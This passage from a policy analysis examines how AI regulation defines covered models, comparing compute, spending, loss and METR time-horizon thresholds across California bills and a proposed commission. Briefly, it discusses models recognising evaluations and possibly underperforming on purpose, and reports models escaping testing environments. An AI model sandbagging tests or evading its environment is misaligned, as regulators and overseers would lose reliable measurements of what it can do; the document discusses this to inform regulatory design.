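Companies that had registered under the interim threshold stayed covered by it until 60 days after the commission published its initial definition. Alder, which registered in February 2027, would have stayed covered through the winter. If the commission had published its definition as soon as it was approved in late April 2028, that coverage would have ended in late June, leaving a gap of a few days before the definition took effect on July 1.

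A newcomer would have had much more freedom. Cedar, a third invented company, is based in Oakland, has $3 billion in capital and spends $900 million a year on research. On October 10, 2027, it finishes its first large model, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and outperforms Alder's on every test. The measure defined a frontier AI company partly by the Frontier Capability Threshold, and in October no threshold would have applied to Cedar. It would not have had to register, plan for harms or give notice of anything until July 2028, when it would have had 60 days to register. In the meantime, it could have published the model's weights without an assessment.

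The commission might have argued that Cedar's model met the measure's general description of the threshold, a material risk of harm. That argument is weak, because the same sentence of the measure leaves the level to be "determined by Commission regulation". The commission's emergency powers would not have helped much either, since the measure applied only to frontier AI companies. SB 53 would still have covered Cedar, because its threshold of 10^26 operations is in a separate statute. A newcomer with a model like Alder's, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would have had no duties under either law.

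The lapse would have affected companies before it happened. A new frontier AI company had 60 days to register, so for any company that qualified after August 1, 2027, the deadline fell after September 30. A lawyer would have advised such a company to wait, because in October it could have argued that it no longer had to register, whereas registering promptly would have kept it subject to the interim threshold until the commission acted.

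Companies that ignored the February deadline might also have benefited, because the continuation covered only registered companies. Unregistered companies would still have been liable for the months before the lapse. If a missing registration counted as a missing report, the penalty could have reached $50,000 a day, or about $12 million for the 240 days from February 2 to September 30. A company facing an annual assessment of up to $20 million might have found that tolerable, though the measure also allowed penalties of up to $50 million for other violations.

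### Should a fallback expire?

There is a reasonable case for a time limit. The interim threshold was crude, especially the exam test, which would have covered models that were no longer near the frontier. Companies should not be subject to such a test indefinitely just because an agency is slow. A time limit would also have put pressure on the commission to act, because if it missed the deadline, it would have had to explain to the public why the state no longer had a threshold for new companies.

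The measure's interim criteria for capability expansions had no expiry date, so they could have become outdated while still in force. One of them required notice when a system improved by 20 percent or more on MMLU, HumanEval, MATH or GSM8K, four older benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. A model that already scored 90 percent would have had to score 108 percent to meet that criterion. It would therefore have stopped working for the best models, and could have stayed in place for years if the commission was slow to replace it. The temporary definition of catastrophic harm had no expiry date either, but Oldham deliberately made it narrower than the permanent one might be, so it would have done less damage if it had lasted.

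But the 150-day limit would have given unregistered companies a reason to delay the commission. A lapse would have embarrassed the commission but benefited those companies, and they could have slowed the rulemaking by filing hundreds of pages of technical objections, since an agency must respond to every relevant comment. Registered companies, which had complied, would have remained under the test even though its crudeness was the reason for the limit. An open-ended fallback can also reward delay, but at least it treats old and new companies alike while they wait.

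SB 1047 handled this better, with a deadline for the first regulation and a fallback that stayed in force after the deadline. Californians can ask a court to order an agency to carry out a legal duty, so a deadline can have some force even if the fallback doesn't expire. Oldham could have combined the two approaches by letting the exam and 48-hour tests expire after 150 days and keeping the compute threshold until the commission replaced it. Alder would then have left the scheme until a definition was ready, which is a real drawback if its model was dangerous. Cedar would have been covered from the day it crossed 10^26 FLOP, and it could have worked that out before training began.

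## 2026: capable models below the compute line, and the bills that followed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A model could therefore be among the best in the world and still be below the 10^26 thresholds of California, New York and Illinois.

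Reinforcement learning does not explain the gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that its totals include training after pre-training. Kaplan wrote that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, considers it consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more compute. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but its smaller models would be exempt from the law's transparency and incident reports, however capable they were.

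Nesov's estimate shows how outsiders can get the number wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips calculating with 8-bit numbers. After Kaplan's statement, he thought 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers more likely. Because an H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, half the chips would perform about a quarter of the operations, or 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 could be too high for similar reasons.

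### The same capability for less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP, alongside the slower rate the Reason Foundation used, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months.

| Time passed | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at a doubling every 16 months |
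|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a legislature would have to halve its compute threshold about every four and a half months to keep covering the same capability. California's yearly review is too infrequent for that. On the ordinary schedule, a new definition would take effect in January 2028. By then, a capability that required 10^26 operations when SB 53 was signed would require about 1.8 × 10^24, compared with 3 × 10^25 at the slower rate.

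The later rows of the table are less reliable than the first two. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. A gain measured on the largest models may therefore shrink when someone tries to reproduce those models' abilities with a hundredth of the compute.

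Algorithms may matter more than larger training runs. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of recent AI progress to them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

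Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it to run the experiments that make training more efficient. But a law that counts the operations used to train one finished model leaves out those experiments.

### Gains that the count leaves out

Ansari lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a very capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a trained model and continue training it, or use more compute when the model answers. Distillation has a similar effect.

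How much these methods help a developer stay below the threshold depends on which compute the law counts. Under SB 53, a developer who enlarges a model would probably have to count the compute from both stages of training, though the total can still be far lower than training the larger model from scratch would take. Distillation helps more, because the law does not mention the compute used to train the larger model from which the smaller one is distilled. A company could keep a frontier model in-house and sell the public a smaller, distilled version that arguably is not a frontier model.

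Inference compute, by contrast, adds nothing to the training total. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts to break into a given kind of network. If a user lets it try 100 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. The user needs no skill to recognize a successful attempt, because it gives the model access to the network.

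Running 100 attempts takes little compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 40 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens per attempt uses 8 × 10^18 operations for all 100. One A100 chip at full speed could do that in about seven hours. Ansari says that a capability requiring 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and more plausible for tasks with checkable answers than for writing a good legal brief. But every training-compute threshold that Ansari examined, including the EU's, excludes inference compute.

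### Why a capability test is hard to put in law

METR's time horizons track capability more directly. METR gives models a large set of tasks that skilled people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long those people took. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in the 150 days that Oldham's initiative allowed its commission to write a definition.

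Such a measure is attractive because it would rise for an efficient model however much compute its developer had used. But it has several weaknesses as a legal test, beginning with saturation. When models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish good models from better ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described this problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the law had set a threshold of 16 hours, roughly as the worked definition in the discussion of Oldham's commission does, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

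The interval was wide partly because the set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. The November update added much longer tasks, which fixes the problem for a while. But timing one person on each of 200 16-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the hours double each time the threshold doubles. A company that faces penalties would also be entitled to ask for more than one timing per task.

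A regulator can also learn little from a time horizon about how well models do work with no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two trials of such work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This might not matter to a regulator concerned about cyberattacks, because a successful break-in is easy to check, but a regulator that used time horizons to predict job losses would probably overestimate them.

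Ansari points out that a model with modest ability of its own can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it memory, outside resources and software that lets it act repeatedly. A regulator would therefore have to decide which tools a model gets during the test. Results from a prescribed, standard set will understate what users can do once they have built something better. If the regulator leaves the choice to the developer, a company that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to look hard for good tools.

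Models may also notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those tests examined the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and the finding does not prove that the model acted differently because of its suspicion. But if a model recognized a test used for a capability threshold, it could deliberately do badly, and the regulator would then have to show that a low score reflected the model's actual ability.

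#### Loss as a third measure

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by their pre-training loss, or by perplexity, an equivalent measure. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks this measure is "directionally much better than just compute", since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

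Kaplan agrees that loss is a far better measure of capability than training compute, but sees three drawbacks, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' capabilities but barely changed their loss. A company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a rule limited only pre-training loss, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path.

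Loss would also be hard for a legislature to use because it depends on the test text and on how a company divides that text into tokens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures therefore can't be compared. A state would need a common set of test passages that no developer had trained on. It also couldn't know a model's loss before pre-training, although developers can forecast loss fairly well.

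### Compute as a filter, and spending as an alternative

These difficulties are the best argument for keeping compute in some form. Ansari reviews critics such as Hooker, who considers the relationship between compute and risk unstable, and defenders such as Pistillo and colleagues, who accept compute thresholds if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari concludes that compute is useful as an initial screen but isn't enough on its own.

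If compute is only a screen, the threshold should be fairly low, because a later stage can exempt a harmless model but can't catch a dangerous one the screen missed. Anthropic's disclosure is then evidence against 10^26 in particular, and much weaker evidence against compute thresholds in general. It also weakens the case for Erben and colleagues' proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which could remove much of a leading developer's range from the presumption of systemic risk. But a lower threshold is easier to defend if the law has a second stage. SB 53 has none for models, so lowering its threshold alone would impose duties on every developer above the new number.

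The second stage could look at the company instead of the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine whole organizations, because risk also comes from a company's hardware and how it makes decisions, and because even unreleased models can do harm. Research spending has some advantages over other ways of choosing which organizations to examine. It does not fall when algorithms improve, unless companies choose to spend less, and it includes the cost of failed experiments and the staff who run them.

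Spending thresholds have problems too. A company that trains recommendation systems and language models on the same chips has to decide how much of the cost counts as frontier research, and will tend to decide in its own favor. Regulators of large companies can tolerate this, since accountants divide shared costs all the time. But a small team that distilled a dangerous model for $5 million would fall far below any plausible threshold, and only a test of the model would close that gap.

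### California's recommendations and a commission that disappeared

By the autumn of 2026 California was already looking for people who could assess AI models. Senate Bill 813 became law on September 9, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how the bill changed before then. At first, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Legislators then replaced this with a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, to be set up by July 2027, which would have written standards for AI auditors and decided which qualified as independent verification organizations.

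The final law has no commission. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to act on the selection and regulation of those organizations. The agency must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the Legislature. The deleted commission would have been much weaker than the one Oldham proposed, because it would not have decided which models the state regulates. The new organizations may still help the state decide that. To qualify, they must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the measurements and methods for doing so. SB 53's present definition uses no such measurements.

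The recommendations that the Governor of California published on November 18 go further. They came from the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. The agency recommends state standards, a shutdown power, a cap on AI that designs its own successors, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

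A law that requires testing during training must define the models it covers in a way that applies before they are finished. That definition can be based on compute or spending, and the bills that followed use both.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a formal co-sponsor of both. Both bills set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. The Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions was not due until January 1, 2027.

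AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and extend it to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 normally allows, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

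Recent incidents are a large part of the argument for the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's test for mandatory reporting. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' voluntary statements.

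AB 1 also replaces SB 53's revenue test with a spending test. SB 27 does the same, but with a higher threshold. Its limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the worked definition, illustrate the effect, assuming all their AI research counts as frontier research.

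| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| Test for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year in frontier research spending | More than $1 billion a year in frontier research spending |
| Alder (6 × 10^25, spends $900 million) | No duties | Heaviest duties | Outside the limits |
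| Birch (2 × 10^26, spends $700 million) | Lighter duties | Heaviest duties | Outside the limits |

AB 1 would cover both Alder, which has the better model, and Birch, whose model is mediocre. The bill replaces one proxy for danger with two, and neither measures what a model can do. If Alder had trained its model with 8 × 10^24 operations, AB 1 would not cover Alder, despite the $900 million.

The new threshold would also cover fewer capable models over time. If AB 1 passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, a model trained that month with 10^25 operations would be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 in September 2026, at Ho and colleagues' rate. The bill would at first roughly restore the coverage that the old threshold provided in autumn 2026.

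#### Limits on development

*Analyzing SB 27* (2026) explains in detail the bill's two direct limits on how companies use AI to build better AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues criticize the bill in the paper, but they support it because they want to slow AI development, and they advised one of its co-sponsors.

Under one limit, a very large developer may devote only a capped share of its computing power to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The other limit is a waiting period that begins when a developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During that period, the developer may train the model further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. Since any change to the weights would restart the waiting period, a company would probably freeze one copy for internal use and keep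 updating another.

Becker left both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. The limits would begin on April 1, 2027, a date that would require an urgency statute and therefore a two-thirds vote in each house. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum amount of compute for safety. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. To enforce capability limits, the Office would need a way to measure capability, and it would face the same problems as any other regulator: saturated benchmarks, disputes over tools, and models that may detect that they are being tested.

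The Office would thus have considerable power over what covered companies may do, and could tighten or loosen those limits within months. The bills themselves set the 10^25 threshold and the dollar amounts that determine which companies are covered, so only the Legislature could revise those numbers unless the final texts expressly delegate that power. The Department of Technology would advise the Legislature on revisions if AB 1 keeps SB 53's yearly review.

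The compute cap would be hard to check at first, because independent verification of the companies' compute reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, each developer could choose how to count operations. For example, a company might use half its chips for research and half for customers. If the research chips calculate with 16-bit numbers and the others with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, research accounts for only a third of all operations, so the company could report a research share of 33 percent instead of 50.

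#### Research with models under 10^25

Lifland and colleagues mainly object that neither limit applies to models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer, so a company could do its AI research with those. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models still available under a waiting period of several months.

That is too strong if Ho and colleagues' estimate is right. Efficiency that grows sixfold a year grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a new model trained with just under 10^25 would match one that took 2.4 × 10^25 half a year earlier. Matching a model trained with 10^26 would take about 15 months. But companies may be improving faster in private than public estimates suggest, and distillation or heavy use of inference compute could close much of the remaining gap. A research agent that can check its own results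 by running code is also the kind of system that benefits most from repeated attempts.

The exemption also weakens the spending test. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 counts only research spending on models above 10^25 toward the $1 billion. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could drop out of the category, and the cap would then no longer apply even to its large models.

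They recommend removing or revising the exemption. A compute floor is usually meant to spare small developers, and a $1 billion spending test already does that, provided it counts all of a company's AI research. SB 27 could then apply its limits to every general-purpose model such a company uses for research, whatever the model's size. Legislators would no longer need to predict how much compute a dangerous research model will take in 2028, but the state would have to inspect the company's books and computing records much more closely than SB 53 requires.

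## How the commission would revise the threshold

A legislature that writes a compute figure into a statute has to guess how capable models of that size will be by the time it next changes the law. Oldham's commission could have revised its threshold by regulation as models improved. The measure provided for a review at least once a year, a revision within 90 days when developments had made the definition outdated, and an emergency revision that took effect immediately.

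### What would have started a revision

The commission had to "review and update" the threshold at least annually, and each update had to take effect within 60 days of publication. Read literally, this required the commission to change the definition every year, even if it still worked. A court would more likely have let the commission review the evidence and leave the threshold unchanged. The commission also had to report each year on whether the threshold covered the right systems and whether the predicted harms were occurring. If it had justified the professional tasks in the worked definition by predicting job losses, it would have had to report publicly on whether those losses were occurring.

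If evidence showed between yearly reviews that the threshold missed systems posing a material risk, the commission would have had 90 days to act. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that took control of 7 of the 20 simulated networks. The model would meet the threshold's network test, but the compute floor of 10^25 FLOP would exclude it. The commission would have had to lower or remove the floor unless it could show that the model was harmless.

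The same deadline applied when AI systems demonstrated "capabilities materially beyond those contemplated in the current definition". This is an odd trigger because a threshold is a minimum, so a new model that completed all 200 professional tasks would already have been covered. The commission might still have needed to add a test for an ability it had not expected. People would have had to consult the commission's written findings to know what a definition had "contemplated", so a careful commission would have recorded how far it expected models to improve.

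The measure did not specify who would decide that the 90 days had begun, and the evidence can arrive late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR skips some releases. In mid-2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The commission could have audited and subpoenaed companies, which would have helped with those it already regulated, but it would have had more trouble finding a dangerous model at a company it had never heard of.

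### Ninety days or 180

The ordinary rulemaking steps barely fit into 90 days. If the evidence had arrived on March 1, the deadline would have been May 30. To fit in 45 days of comment and about 42 days of review by the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), the commission would have had to publish its proposal by March 4 and send OAL the file on the day comments closed, with no time to answer them. A substantial change to the text would have added 15 days of comment and missed the deadline. If OAL doesn't act within its time limit, the regulation counts as approved, according to the statute as FindLaw reproduces it, but the commission could not have made OAL act sooner.

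A contested technical rule would take much longer than the minimum. Developers just above a new threshold would dispute the tests, and the commission would probably have to repeat some of them. The economic assessment required for a major regulation would add another 60 days. The commission could propose a good revision within 90 days but would be unlikely to finish it in that time.

Oldham also wrote a second deadline for the same events. Section 2(b)(4) gave the commission 90 days, while section 9(d)(3) gave it 180 days to review and update its regulations when capabilities advanced beyond the current definitions or the thresholds failed to cover risky systems. The longer period is more realistic, since the required periods add up to 102 days if the commission makes one substantial change to its text, or 162 if the regulation is also major.

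The 90-day deadline would probably have prevailed, because courts usually apply a specific provision over a general one and section 2(b)(4) deals only with this threshold. Another reading gives both sections a purpose by having the commission revise the threshold within 90 days and then giving it until day 180 to revise the rules that depend on it, such as those on capability expansions. Little in the text suggests that Oldham intended this. A company fighting a hurried revision would have cited the 180-day deadline, while a group suing over a slow revision would have cited the 90-day deadline.

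Only section 9(d)(3) required the commission to correct a threshold that covered too much. If evidence showed that the threshold captured systems posing no material risk, the commission would have had 180 days to respond, twice as long as it had to add a dangerous model. Some difference is reasonable, because missing a dangerous model could lead to deaths, whereas covering a harmless one mostly costs its developer money. But if Oldham had wanted that difference, the two deadlines would probably have appeared together.

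*Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests a remedy that could work faster for a single developer. A law can exempt a model from certain duties if, for example, it has been deployed for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. Oldham's text let a company ask the commission whether it met the definition, but gave a company that met it no way to seek an exemption.

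### Emergency revisions

The commission could have convened an emergency review if at least four of its seven members found that technological developments required an immediate revision, if the Governor requested one on public safety grounds, or if an AI system demonstrated a capability that posed a clear and immediate risk of catastrophic harm. The Governor would have appointed only three members, too few to make that finding alone. The commission could also have refused the Governor's request, because the text used the word "may" for convening a review.

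The third situation would have been hard to identify at first because the commission still had to define catastrophic harm by regulation. The temporary definition, which included harm that killed ten or more people, was written for emergency orders and was not clearly meant for threshold revisions. This would have mattered little, since four commissioners could have acted on their own finding.

California agencies already have an emergency procedure under section 11346.1 of the Government Code (reproduced by Counsel Stack). It differs from the commission's procedure in several ways.

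| | Oldham's measure | California APA |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Any of the three situations above | Specific facts showing that serious harm requires immediate action |
| Before it takes effect | Publication | Usually 5 working days' notice, then up to 10 days of OAL review, including 5 for comments |
| Public comment afterwards | Expedited, within 30 days | Ordinary procedure, if the agency wants to keep the rule |
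| Duration | 180 days, unless confirmed by standard rulemaking | 180 days, plus up to two extensions of 90 days each |
| If an emergency amendment lapses | Not stated | The earlier text returns |

The ordinary emergency procedure would have been about two and a half weeks slower, and harder to justify. OAL's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?* explains that an agency must support its finding of emergency with substantial evidence, and that convenience or speculation is not enough, so a forecast that next year's models would be dangerous would probably not have qualified. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 11349.6* shows that OAL must reject the regulation if the situation is not an emergency.

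It is uncertain whether the commission could have bypassed OAL. Under the measure, emergency revisions "shall take effect upon publication", but it also required the commission to follow California APA procedures when it defined the threshold. Under section 11346 of the Government Code, later legislation changes those procedures only if it does so expressly. OAL notes that a statute can expressly declare a situation an emergency, in which case the agency need not prove that one exists. Such a declaration would have settled much of the doubt, but Oldham's text did not include one.

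The 180-day limit might also have been too short. In January 2019, California approved emergency building standards that let hospitals apply for more time to complete earthquake safety upgrades. The California Building Standards Commission's *Emergency Rulemaking* records that the state extended the standards by 90 days in July so that officials could finish the permanent rule. Oldham's measure allowed no extensions. The California APA also keeps an emergency rule in force while OAL reviews the permanent version, provided the agency submits it in time. Oldham's measure required the commission to have "confirmed" its revision within 180 days. If that meant final approval, the commission would have had to send OAL the file by about day 138 to leave time for its review.

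An ordinary emergency regulation might have filled the nine-month gap after the interim threshold lapsed, because it could have lasted 360 days with both extensions. The commission would have known from its first day that the threshold would lapse, so it would have had to explain why it had not adopted a non-emergency regulation in time. The 150-day limit was a good explanation. The commission would also have needed evidence of serious harm, and the possibility that a company might build a dangerous model may not have been enough. It might have had to wait until a company like Cedar finished one.

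### Companies that a revision newly covers

Revisions would have applied only going forward. If a new threshold covered an already released model that the old one had not, the commission could not have penalized the company for releasing it without a notice. But the model would have been covered from then on, as long as the company controlled it.

A company that first met the definition because of a revision would have had 90 days from the effective date to comply. Other new frontier AI companies would have had 60 days to register under the measure's general rule. If a revision took effect on April 1, a company it newly covered would have had until June 30, while a company that became covered the same day because it had finished a better model would have had to register by May 31. The extra time was only for companies newly covered by a revision, so if Alder was already covered and a revision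 added its small hacking model, Alder would have had no grace period for that model.

Ninety days is reasonable after an ordinary revision, which companies can anticipate during the comment period, but it is poorly suited to an emergency revision. A newly covered company could spend the first half of the 180 days preparing, comply during the second half, and then leave the scheme if the commission did not confirm the revision.

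The commission could issue emergency orders only to frontier AI companies, but an emergency revision would still have made the company one on the day of publication. The next day, the commission could arguably have ordered it to stop a dangerous deployment, since a company does not need 90 days to prepare for an order that takes effect immediately.

### How quickly a number ages

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 1.8-fold in 90 days, threefold in 180 days and tenfold in a year. A yearly update could take effect up to 60 days after publication, so a threshold might be 14 months old before the next one replaced it. By then, the time horizons of the best models would have grown about 15-fold.

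The growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its older tasks and 89 days with an updated set, or 10-fold and 17-fold growth in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A change of that size to a 3.6-month doubling time would still imply roughly 8- to 13-fold growth a year.

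A model's time horizon in hours was much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide it by 2.3. A model measured at 16 hours could really have a time horizon of about 7 or 37 hours. A regulator could therefore be fairly sure that its threshold was going out of date but unsure which models met it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that the trend describes real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those OpenAI's models could handle inside the company, and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. This evidence is probably more relevant than METR's to a threshold based on job losses, which might need only a yearly review. METR's faster trend probably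 fits the network test better, so that test might have needed revising sooner.

#### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

The measure let the commission use any objective, measurable criteria tied to its required factors. The commission could therefore have adopted a formula that changed the threshold automatically (an indexed threshold), or a test that compared each model with the best current ones (a relative threshold). Suppose the best public model starts with a time horizon of 32 hours and the threshold starts at 16 hours. In the table, the indexed threshold doubles every 3.6 months, and the relative threshold is always half the best model's time horizon.

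| | At the start | One year later, if models double every 3.6 months | One year later, if models double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 32 hours | 323 hours | 105 hours |
| Fixed threshold | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Indexed threshold | 16 hours | 161 hours | 161 hours |
| Relative threshold | 16 hours | 161 hours | 52 hours |

The fixed threshold keeps covering the same ability, but more models have it over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same effect for a compute threshold. Their median estimate was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover about 14 to 16 new models each year. These forecasts date from April 2025 and rely on public estimates of compute, which Kaplan says have typically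 been too high for Anthropic's models. The contrast between a growing total under the fixed threshold and a steady yearly number under the relative one is more reliable than the counts.

To index a threshold, the commission has to forecast how fast models will improve. If their time horizons doubled only every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, the indexed threshold in the table would overtake the best model after about seven and a half months and then cover no models. Even experts find the pace hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her predictions for software engineering much too conservative. METR's November figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to her January prediction, though on harder tasks, so a commission that had sped up its index in March might have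 overreacted.

Indexing works better for a compute floor, which has to fall as algorithms improve. With the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a floor of 10^25 FLOP would drop to about 1.7 × 10^24 after a year and cover roughly the same capability. If progress were slower than estimated, the floor would be too low and more developers would have to run tests, but a harmless model could still score below the capability threshold and be exempt from the other duties.

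A relative threshold can't rise above the best model, but it can stop covering a model that is still just as dangerous. A model that can help design a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. Kumar and Manning therefore say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. Oldham's measure required the commission to find the level at which systems pose a material risk, so a purely relative test would have been hard to justify. Such a test might suit SB 53 better, since that law is meant to cover models at the frontier.

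A relative threshold is also less predictable, because a competitor's release can move it overnight. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would keep the same reference model for three months at a time. Oldham's commission would probably have done best to combine fixed capability tests with a falling compute floor.

### If the commission was late

If the commission missed a deadline for reviewing a company's capability expansion, the company could have asked the Sacramento superior court to declare the expansion approved. The court had to grant the request unless the commission had good cause for the delay. People who wanted an overdue threshold had no similar remedy. Residents could sue over "ongoing violations" after giving 30 days' notice, but that provision appeared among the penalties for companies and may not have applied to the commission.

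They could instead have sought a writ of mandate, a court order that makes a public body perform a legal duty, under section 1085 of the Code of Civil Procedure. In *Common Cause v. Board of Supervisors* (1989), California's Supreme Court explained that courts can make officials exercise discretion when the law requires them to, but can't make them exercise it in a particular way.

If 14 months had passed without a yearly review, a judge could have ordered the commission to conduct one and set a timetable for it. The judge could not have told the commission to choose 10 hours instead of 16, or excused it from taking public comments. After the review, the commission could have kept the threshold at 16 hours if it had good reasons.

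The 90-day revisions would have been harder to enforce, because the commission could have denied that any model was "materially" beyond what it had contemplated. Anyone planning to sue could first have petitioned the commission to amend the regulation. Under the California APA, an agency has 30 days to deny such a petition in writing, with reasons, or schedule a hearing, so a denial would have given the petitioner something specific to challenge. An emergency review would have been hard to force, because the commission could choose whether to convene one.

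The old threshold would normally have stayed in force during the lawsuit. If the case took a year, time horizons could have grown tenfold before the commission began the rulemaking the court had ordered. An automatic consequence might have worked better, such as halving the compute floor whenever a yearly review was more than 60 days late. Developers just below the floor would then have had a reason to want the commission to finish on time.

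## Challenging the threshold as arbitrary or unsupported

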